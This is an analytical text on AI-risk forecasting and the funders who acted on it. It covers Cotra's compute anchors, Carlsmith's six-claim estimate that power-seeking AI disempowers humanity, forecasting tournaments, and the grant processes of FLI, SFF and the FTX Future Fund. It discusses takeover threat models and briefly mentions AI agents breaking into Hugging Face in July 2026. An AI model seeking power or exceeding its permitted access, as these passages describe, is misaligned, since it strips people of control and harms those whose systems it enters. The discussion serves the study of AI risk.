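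## Forecasts and probability estimates as grounds for spending

In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, without using a formal model. Two Open Philanthropy researchers later tried to give such estimates a firmer basis. Ajeya Cotra circulated a draft report in 2020 on when transformative AI might arrive, and in 2021 Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI would escape human control and cause a catastrophe. The reports came too late to explain why Open Philanthropy entered the field, but they stated the funder's assumptions precisely enough for others to test them.

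### Biological anchors

Cotra asked when a developer could afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI model. Researchers measure computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Her method, described in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made six guesses, or "anchors", about how much computation had gone into producing it.
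2. Give each anchor a weight according to how plausible it seems.
3. Project how much computation the largest project could buy in each later year.
4. Add up the probability that the required amount will be affordable by a given year.

| Anchor | What the training is compared to | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
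| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

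For the third step, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's annual output. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

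If affordable computation grows 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold error in an anchor moves the forecast date by less than two years, so averaging anchors that differ by a factor of ten trillion is less absurd than it may seem. The growth rate matters more, because it affects the time needed to reach every anchor.

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra cautioned that her numbers were "very much in flux" and did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. One reader compared her framework to a climate model. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky was more reserved, because many experts had worked on climate models for decades and Cotra's method had little history. He still thought it gave the best available estimate. In a later defence, he described the method as a way of "bounding, not pinpointing" the date of transformative AI.

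### One wrong input

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040, and gave a 35% chance that it would arrive by 2036. By 2026 many forecasters expected it before 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examined where Cotra's forecast went wrong, using figures from John Crox's review of a successor model by Tom Davidson. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, and she was right that larger training runs would drive progress. But she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency actually tripled each year.

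Her figure came mainly from a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because she thought a narrow benchmark might exaggerate progress on harder tasks. She also admitted spending less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

This error and smaller ones in the same direction made a large difference. Effective computation, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Reaching the medium-horizon anchor from there takes about 21 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030.

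Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounted that Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method and expected AI sooner. He thought that if deep learning looked likely to take until the 2050s, researchers would find something faster first. He was closer on the timing, though so far no new approach has been necessary.

Another criticism is that a flexible model can support almost any date. One person who adjusted Cotra's inputs recalled getting a median of about 2030. When a critic asked why he didn't admit that he had started with an intuition and then looked for inputs to match it, he replied that working through the model had changed his intuition.

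The episode is a fairly good argument for building rough models, because Cotra's readers could find the wrong number and replace it, whereas they could only have disagreed with an unexplained guess of 2050. It is a weaker argument for acting on a model's published probabilities. Cotra used a single number for each main growth rate instead of a range, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warned that this made the model overconfident. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour. A funder that took her probabilities literally would have saved too much money for later decades.

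### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive don't measure how dangerous it will be. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, make plans to reach objectives, and understand what they could gain by having power over people.

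His argument has six claims, and the probability of each one is conditional on the earlier ones being true. The last two columns below show what happens to the final result if one probability changes by ten percentage points and the others stay the same.

| Claim | Carlsmith's probability | Result if 10 points higher | Result if 10 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
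| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% (at 100%) | 4.6% |

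Multiplying Carlsmith's own figures gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Small changes to several probabilities in the table can greatly change the overall estimate, though any one of them has little effect. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. Few people can tell whether their confidence in a claim like the third is 40% or 50%, so the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Adding eight points to each of the first five probabilities would have produced that increase.

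Carlsmith gave reasons for doubt at most steps. Testing might reveal dangerous systems before anyone used them widely, and smaller accidents might prompt governments to act. A trillion dollars of damage equals about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of all humanity being disempowered. But he also worried that the least careful developers would go ahead and put pressure on the rest.

He also warned against taking the numbers too seriously. People who multiply the probabilities of many steps may get a result that is too low, because they hesitate to call any step nearly certain or forget that the steps tend to be true together. Catastrophe could also happen by a route that his six claims leave out. But he distrusted detailed stories about the future in general, and he knew that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

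### The same argument with other people's numbers

Reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities. Later, superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, did the same for the forecasting company Good Judgment. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports the results. The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of the superforecasters and two reviewers, Thorstad and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

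| Claim | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 77% | 80% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safety much harder | 40% | 75% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 4. Very damaging power-seeking | 65% | 90% | 25% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 40% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 44% | 0.2% | 0.00002% |
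| Overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 1% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo's overall estimate is more than three million times Thorstad's, although they agree almost exactly on the first claim. They disagree mainly about how hard safety will be and whether a large accident would end in humanity losing control.

The last two rows also differ, because the superforecasters' median answers multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked for the overall probability directly. The product of the medians doesn't have to match the overall estimate, and Kokotajlo worried that multiplying many steps gives too low a result. Still, an estimate that changes fivefold depending on how the question is asked can't be very precise.

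Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after seeing these results. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure that superforecasters' skill extended to questions about 2070. He also thought their 40% for the sixth claim was largely a moral judgment, on which a forecasting record gives them little authority. These replies are reasonable, but almost anyone could use them to keep their original opinion.

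The project began at the FTX Future Fund, a foundation that also offered a prize for changing its estimates. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding, even though the check might undermine an argument by one of Open Philanthropy's own researchers.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could reduce such disagreements. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute counted 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages of forecasting and debate.

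The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that helped others forecast better. Nobody can yet score a prediction about 2100, so participants also predicted one another's answers.

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the specialists gave a 12% chance. Months of discussion did little to narrow these gaps.

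The tournament is better evidence that the two groups started far apart than that good arguments cannot change their minds. A participant who commented on Carlsmith's post said that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup. They thought most superforecasters had not studied the arguments in depth and that people who wrote about the tournament made it sound more thorough than it was. This is one person's experience.

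Forecasting records don't settle whether to trust superforecasters or experts more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

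A later analysis of the tournament found a possible bias among forecasters who were worried about AI. Strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The researchers suggested this might be because people look harder for evidence that supports their beliefs when they can't soon be proved wrong. That could apply equally to people who are sure AI is safe.

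### Timelines in 2026

The same institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and 25% on after 2065.

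These dates depend on a demanding definition. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used an earlier milestone called the "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the group said that its timelines had shortened slightly since its previous update and that it was somewhat more confident in them. A forecaster could expect an automated coder within a few years and still accept the panel's date for AGI, because law, medicine and management may take much longer to automate than programming.

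There is direct evidence that the panel underestimated the pace of AI progress on one measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

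The experts' median forecast for eight-hour tasks was 2030. The record of 3.1 hours needs to double about 1.4 times to reach eight, which would happen in the autumn of 2027 even if it doubled only once a year. This suggests that the panel's longer-range forecasts may also be too late, although progress on software tasks may not carry over to every occupation.

The panel has changed its opinion slowly. Its experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 at 7.86 on a ten-point scale in the summer of 2025 and at 8.06 nine months later. Level 8 on this scale is a technology of the century, such as electricity. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible in a single median date.

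### Faster AI does not confirm the estimates of catastrophe

People who funded AI safety early can fairly say that events have supported their expectations about AI capabilities. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least 10% within 20 years now looks cautious. But progress in capabilities is mainly evidence for the first of Carlsmith's six claims. If that claim were certain and the other figures stayed the same, his estimate would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%, and the product of the superforecasters' probabilities would still be under 0.3%.

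Faster progress could affect the later claims too, since researchers would have less time to make systems safe and governments less time to react. It could also produce early accidents that make everyone more careful, and benchmark scores do not show which effect is stronger.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* supports this distinction. The institute brought together people worried about AI and sceptics, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group cared most about whether alignment research was working, while the sceptics cared more about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI systems. Progress in many AI capabilities was not among the most important questions. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closer to the evidence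 the sceptics were looking for than any test score, although one incident is very far from humanity losing power. The two groups also disagreed less about long periods than about the near future, so part of their dispute was over when the danger would come.

Some philosophers doubt that power-seeking is likely. Carlsmith relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all have reason to gain power, because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this idea, which none of its leading defences establishes. An agent may have some reason to gain power without having enough reason to overthrow humanity, particularly if its developers have trained it not to. Improvements in computing speed or coding scores do not answer this objection.

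### Whether such numbers can guide decisions

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no established theory from which to calculate its probability. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody can measure how good their judgment is on events of this kind.

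Even a long series of similar events might not be enough to measure a forecaster's accuracy on rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none happens, the result is consistent with both forecasts, because it had a 37% chance under the first and a 90% chance under the second. In the tournament, the two groups had similar records on questions with known answers, but their estimates of the chance of extinction still differed eightfold.

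The usual reply is that donors who refuse to estimate the risk still have to decide whether to fund work on it. Carlsmith points out that our actions will often express "bets" about the future whether or not we make forecasts. A donor who gives nothing to AI safety because the risk is unknown acts as if the risk were negligible. Astral Codex Ten adds that an unreliable forecast can be wrong in either direction, as Cotra's was, so uncertainty is not a reason to assume everything will be fine.

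This reply shows that the donor must choose, but not that an estimate will improve the choice. That depends on how much the answer would change across the disputed range. In the earlier calculation, which counts only people alive today, bednets save a life for about $4,000. The table gives the cost of saving a life through AI safety under both of the tournament's estimates and two guesses about what $1 billion of spending achieves. It ignores that many people alive today will die of other causes before 2100.

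| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | $1 billion prevents 1 case in 100 | $1 billion prevents 1 case in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $3,300 | $33,000 |
| 3% (AI specialists) | $420 | $4,200 |

AI safety spending is more cost-effective than bednets under the optimistic guess about what it achieves, even using the superforecasters' risk estimate, but slightly less cost-effective under the less optimistic guess, even using the specialists' estimate. A donor therefore needs to know what the money achieves at least as much as how large the risk is. Forecasters have worked much harder on estimating the risk, and in his report Carlsmith deliberately left aside the question of which interventions could lower it.

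Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against governments than against donors. A foundation that acts on a shaky 5% risk estimate mostly risks its own money. A government that restricts AI because of the same estimate also burdens people who think the true figure is one in a million, and it owes them better reasons than a forecaster's confidence. Some policies still make sense across most of the range of estimates, such as requiring developers to report serious accidents. A ban on further development is much harder to justify without believing something close to the high estimates.

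The case for rough numbers is stronger when people use them to find out where they disagree. Carlsmith preferred them to phrases such as "significant risk", which might mean 1% to one reader and 50% to another. From his six estimates, Kokotajlo and Thorstad could see that they agreed about what developers could build but disagreed about whether safe systems would be much harder to make. Researchers can study that question, but they would have nowhere to begin if the dispute were only over whether the overall probability is 65% or 0.00002%.

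## Three funds built on technology fortunes

A donor who accepts a high estimate of the risk from AI still has to choose whom to fund without knowing whose research will matter. Three funds built on technology fortunes handled this problem differently. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held an open competition and let experts judge the entries. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a panel whose members can each support a project that the others dislike. The FTX Future Fund gave budgets to more than 100 people outside its staff and offered prizes for arguments that changed its views on AI. It collapsed less than nine months after its launch, and the field suddenly lost a large donor.

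### The Future of Life Institute

Five people founded FLI in March 2014, among them the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had become rich by co-founding Skype. In January 2015 FLI brought together AI researchers from universities and companies at the Puerto Rico conference that later influenced Karnofsky. It also circulated an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed it.

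A list of research priorities accompanied the letter and split the technical problem into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, and validity means checking that the specification describes what people want. If engineers prove that a delivery drone never leaves its permitted area, they have verified it, but the design is still invalid if that area includes a motorway. Security means protecting the system from attackers, and control concerns whether people can correct a system after they discover a mistake.

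Researchers could work on these questions without knowing how AGI would be built. The list also covered law, ethics and jobs, so people who doubted that AGI was coming also had reasons to sign. This breadth helped make the subject respectable, but it makes the signatures poor evidence of how many researchers feared extinction.

Musk gave $10 million for a research programme, and Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million. Nearly 300 teams applied to the first competition, and FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, an average of roughly $190,000. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre led by Bostrom. Other teams studied how AI systems could explain their decisions, or how automated traders might affect financial markets.

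An open competition suits a funder that doesn't know the right approach, because applicants bring ideas the funder hasn't thought of. But expert reviewers tend to prefer work that resembles what they already know. In 2015 this preference favoured problems close to existing computer science, and a strange proposal might have scored badly even if it would later have proved important.

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI a huge quantity of a dog-themed coin that its promoters had sent him unasked. FLI reported $665.8 million from the gift, more than 60 times what Musk had given. That July, it announced a $25 million grant programme funded by Buterin.

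Since then FLI has become better known for campaigning. In March 2023 it published a letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Musk and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it, but no leading developer paused. The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell objected that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and distracted from harm that AI was already doing. FLI had more success lobbying for the EU's AI Act to cover general systems such as GPT-4. By September 2026 more than a million people had signed a declaration it organised, whose demands include a ban on superintelligence until developers can prove it safe.

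The gift may not be why FLI changed direction, since public interest in AI also rose sharply after 2022. But an organisation with that much money can start a campaign without persuading another donor, and it also has to catch its own mistakes. FLI once offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by a far-right Swedish newspaper, and withdrew the offer only some months later, when its background checks revealed the paper's politics.

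### How the S-process works

Tallinn is also the main donor behind SFF, which began making grants in 2019. It chooses them with a method called the S-process, which Tallinn developed with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. The S stands for "simulation", according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. In recent rounds it has worked like this:

1. Organisations apply. A separate group of "speculation granters" can send urgent money at once, and an application that attracts at least $10,000 from them goes into the main round.
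2. Tallinn chooses the "recommenders" who will evaluate the applications.
3. For each organisation, every recommender draws a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be after the organisation has received a given amount. The curve usually falls, because the first $100,000 might keep a small group open while the tenth pays for work it could postpone.
4. The recommenders meet several times, discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
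5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values the next dollar in each one's hands. These curves determine their budgets.
6. The software makes the recommenders take turns. On each turn, a recommender gives $1,000 to the organisation that is highest on their own curves, counting what everyone has already given it. This continues until the budgets run out.
7. Tallinn can see how the grants would change if he trusted the recommenders differently. He then adjusts the amounts and makes the final decision.

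Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, are assessing three applicants, one of which is a theory lab. Ana thinks alignment needs new theory, while Ben thinks the lab will only speed up AI development. The table gives invented scores for each additional $100,000.

| Recommender | Applicant | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Theory lab | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Ana | Testing lab | 7 | 5 | 3 |
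| Ana | Policy group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | Theory lab | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | Testing lab | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | Policy group | 8 | 6 | 4 |

In this simplified example, each recommender has $300,000 and gives $100,000 per turn. Ana gives her first $100,000 to the theory lab, and Ben gives his to the testing lab. Ana then scores the theory lab's second $100,000 at 8 and the testing lab's second at 5, so she gives to the theory lab again. Ben gives to the policy group because he scores its first $100,000 at 8 and the testing lab's second at 7. In the last turn, Ana gives to the theory lab and Ben to the testing lab.

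| Applicant | Ana and Ben direct $300,000 each | Ana directs $100,000, Ben $500,000 | Both follow one averaged list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory lab | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Testing lab | $200,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Policy group | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

If every grant needed both votes, only the testing lab would get money. Under the S-process, the theory lab gets the most money because one person believes in it strongly. This approach is useful when experts disagree about which research will matter and any of them might be right. But Ben's score of zero has the same effect whether he thinks the lab is useless or dangerous, so he can stop the grant only by persuading Ana or Tallinn.

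The last column resembles SFF's Synthetic Mean Recommender, which spends a budget according to the average of everyone's curves. It helps projects that many people like moderately and nobody loves. However, averaging assumes that a 7 from Ana means the same as a 7 from Ben, while the turn-taking only requires each of them to be consistent.

### The 2025 round

SFF had expected to give $10–20 million in 2025. It recommended $34.33 million, according to *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), and speculation grants above the recommended amounts brought the expected total to $34.92 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counted 89 recipients, so the average was about $386,000. Roughly $9.7 million of the total was matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors contributed. SFF introduced these pledges partly to make recipients less dependent on one source.

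Six of the twelve recommenders in 2025 sat on the Main Track. Three sat on a Fairness Track, which gave extra weight to fairness, and three on a Freedom Track, which gave extra weight to freedom. The Freedom Track's recommenders had expected to direct $2–4 million but directed $14 million, while the Fairness Track's directed $1.8 million. The table shows which recommenders supplied the money for some of the larger grants.

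| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Averaged curves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| PIBBSS, which brings scientists from other fields into AI safety | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
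| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

These differences suggest how much a grant can depend on who is on the panel, but they exaggerate the disagreement, because once one recommender has funded a project, others who like it can spend their money elsewhere. MIRI's row also reflects conflict-of-interest rules. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, and SFF's rules have barred people from funding organisations with which they have a conflict.

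Because the curves continue beyond the available money, SFF can also simulate a larger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the results for other donors. With another $5 million, METR would have received $220,000 more, and with another $15 million it would have received $1.21 million more. The biosecurity group SecureBio would have received $780,000 more in the first case and $950,000 more in the second. These results are easy to produce, but they rely on parts of the curves that recommenders had less reason to think about carefully.

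### Too little time to investigate

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has been a recommender three times. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), he compared the job to "blitz chess". He had well over 100 charities to evaluate, and about $1 million depended on his decisions alone. He read most applications once. Even for the promising ones, he mostly held a phone call of 30 to 60 minutes and did little further research. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), he wrote that he had again spent far more than the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every exciting application.

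People short of time rely on acquaintances. Zvi felt most confident when someone he trusted worked on a project or vouched for it, or when he could check a major achievement himself. He admitted that this favoured insiders and that he probably hadn't corrected for it enough. The software doesn't solve this problem, because it only combines the recommenders' opinions, however they formed them.

The process has also rewarded large requests. In 2021, recommenders chose the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would become useless, and how the curve bent in between. If v is the value of the first dollar, A is the largest useful amount and the curve is a straight line, the value of the next dollar after x dollars is

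v(1 − x/A).

If an applicant could use only $100,000, its score would fall to zero at that amount. If it could make a case for $500,000, its score at $100,000 would still be 80% of its starting value, v. Zvi pointed out after the 2021 round that this gave applicants an incentive to ask for more, and in 2024 he saw many ask for far more than they had ever spent. By then recommenders could draw curves in several segments, so they could rate the first $100,000 highly and everything beyond it at zero. Zvi also made a separate pass through the applications to avoid rewarding inflated requests.

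He continued to support some research that would take a long time to have an impact, particularly mathematical work of the kind MIRI once did. He gave it less weight than in 2021 because AGI seemed closer, but he wasn't sure enough about the timing or the route to drop it. He gave low scores to training programmes, partly because he expected other recommenders to fund them. This saves money if he is right, but if everyone on a panel makes the same guess, a good programme may get nothing.

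### The FTX Future Fund's experiments

The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 with much larger plans. It belonged to the FTX Foundation, which got most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who had written about fanaticism with Teruji Thomas, left Open Philanthropy to run it. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) described plans to distribute at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion. The staff especially wanted to fund projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

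Its most distinctive method was regranting, in which it gave chosen individuals budgets to make grants on their own judgement. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) explains that the fund did this because large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. A biologist, for example, may know a talented student whom no foundation has heard of. The fund began with 21 regrantors and expanded to more than 100 in April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked each proposed grant for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours, but left the regrantors to judge its quality.

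Suppose each of 100 regrantors has a 2% chance of discovering an obscure but excellent project. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

But if each regrantor has a 2% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one, the probability that somebody proposes it is also 87%. Effective altruists call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Regranting therefore works well only if the central staff can recognise harmful projects without rejecting the unusual ones they hired regrantors to find. The staff had only three days to do this.

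The fund also held a three-week open call that drew more than 1,700 applications, and its staff made large grants on their own initiative. The totals below come from *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022), by Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, William MacAskill and two colleagues.

| Method | Grants and investments | Amount | Average | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | $185,000 | 35% |
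| Open call | 69 | $27M | $391,000 | 19% |
| Staff's own choices | 25 | $73M | $2.9M | 7% |
| **All** | **262** | **$132M** | **$504,000** | **15%** |

More than half the money went out by the most conventional method. Regranting was less decentralised than it looked, because 11 grants of at least $500,000 made up $23 million of its $31 million. The staff thought the open call had gone somewhat worse than expected but was still worth the cost. They were more hopeful about regranting and guessed it should continue in some form.

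The fund kept its list of regrantors private. Some readers of the update thought this was unfair to applicants without connections. Others replied that a public list would lead to flattery and to proposals written to please a particular regrantor. Another reader suggested revisiting rejected applications a few years later to see whether the funded projects had done better, which would have tested the three methods. By September the fund had committed about $160 million. The staff planned a systematic review of regranting in October, but the fund had collapsed by mid-November, so no comparison of long-term results followed.

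### Prizes for changing the fund's mind

On 23 September 2022 the fund launched its Worldview Prize. Beckstead wrote that the fund's interest in AI depended on hard judgments that outsiders had not examined enough, and that it was really possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow". It was also possible, he wrote, that AI deserved even more attention, or that the fund was worrying about the wrong parts of the problem. He published his own probabilities and the changes to them that would earn a prize.

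| Claim | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No such prize |

This is an unusual way for a donor to respond to deep uncertainty, and it makes financial sense. The fund expected to allocate hundreds of millions of dollars based on these beliefs. If it spent $300 million, a $1.5 million prize would cost 0.5% of that, and the fund would pay only if it had learned something that might redirect much of the rest.

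Beckstead and his colleagues would decide whether they had changed their own minds, which gave them a reason to resist. They therefore asked for an independent panel of superforecasters, who could give an entrant the staff had wrongly passed over a prize that could reach $200,000 or more. Entrants also had more to gain by disputing the 15% figure. Someone who thought it was exactly right could win at most $200,000, for a standard reference work, while someone who argued for 2% or 80% could win $1.5 million. One critic complained that the contest was about how likely disaster was and did nothing to find solutions, and pointed out that the fund would probably still want to pay for safety research even if the likelihood were 7%.

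After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead added a note saying that the prizes would probably never be paid. On 21 November, Open Philanthropy announced its own contest in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2022). The contest accepted work published since the day the FTX competition opened, so people who had already started writing still had a chance at a prize. But the prizes totaled only $225,000, less than a sixth of one top FTX prize.

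The contest attracted 135 entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*), and Open Philanthropy divided the money among six winners. One winning entry, by the economists Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, looked at real interest rates. If investors expected AI to make them much richer soon, or to kill them, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates would rise. Long-term real rates were low, so the three concluded that investors did not expect either outcome within a few decades. The argument assumes that investors had thought about AGI at all. Karnofsky had faced the same difficulty when he tried to interpret the silence of AI experts.

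Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its persuasion tournament. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for being willing to reward sceptics. But its AI grants later grew steeply, so if the contest changed its staff's opinions, it did not persuade them that AI was a minor issue.

### Bankruptcy and clawbacks

In early November 2022, a news report showed that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, depended heavily on a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not repay them because Alameda had been using it. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation statement, the staff questioned the honesty of the business that had funded their work and warned that many promised grants would never be paid.

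Some grantees had hired people or left jobs because they were promised money they had not yet received. Others had the money but did not know whether they could keep it. American bankruptcy law allows the managers of a failed company to recover, or "claw back", many payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy. Gifts are especially vulnerable because the company got nothing of equal value in return, and the recipient can lose the money even if it knew nothing about the fraud.

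The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety laboratory founded by Paul Christiano, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed in 2023 to repay about $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. FTX's new managers also investigated $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. Some recipients faced legal claims for grants they had already spent.

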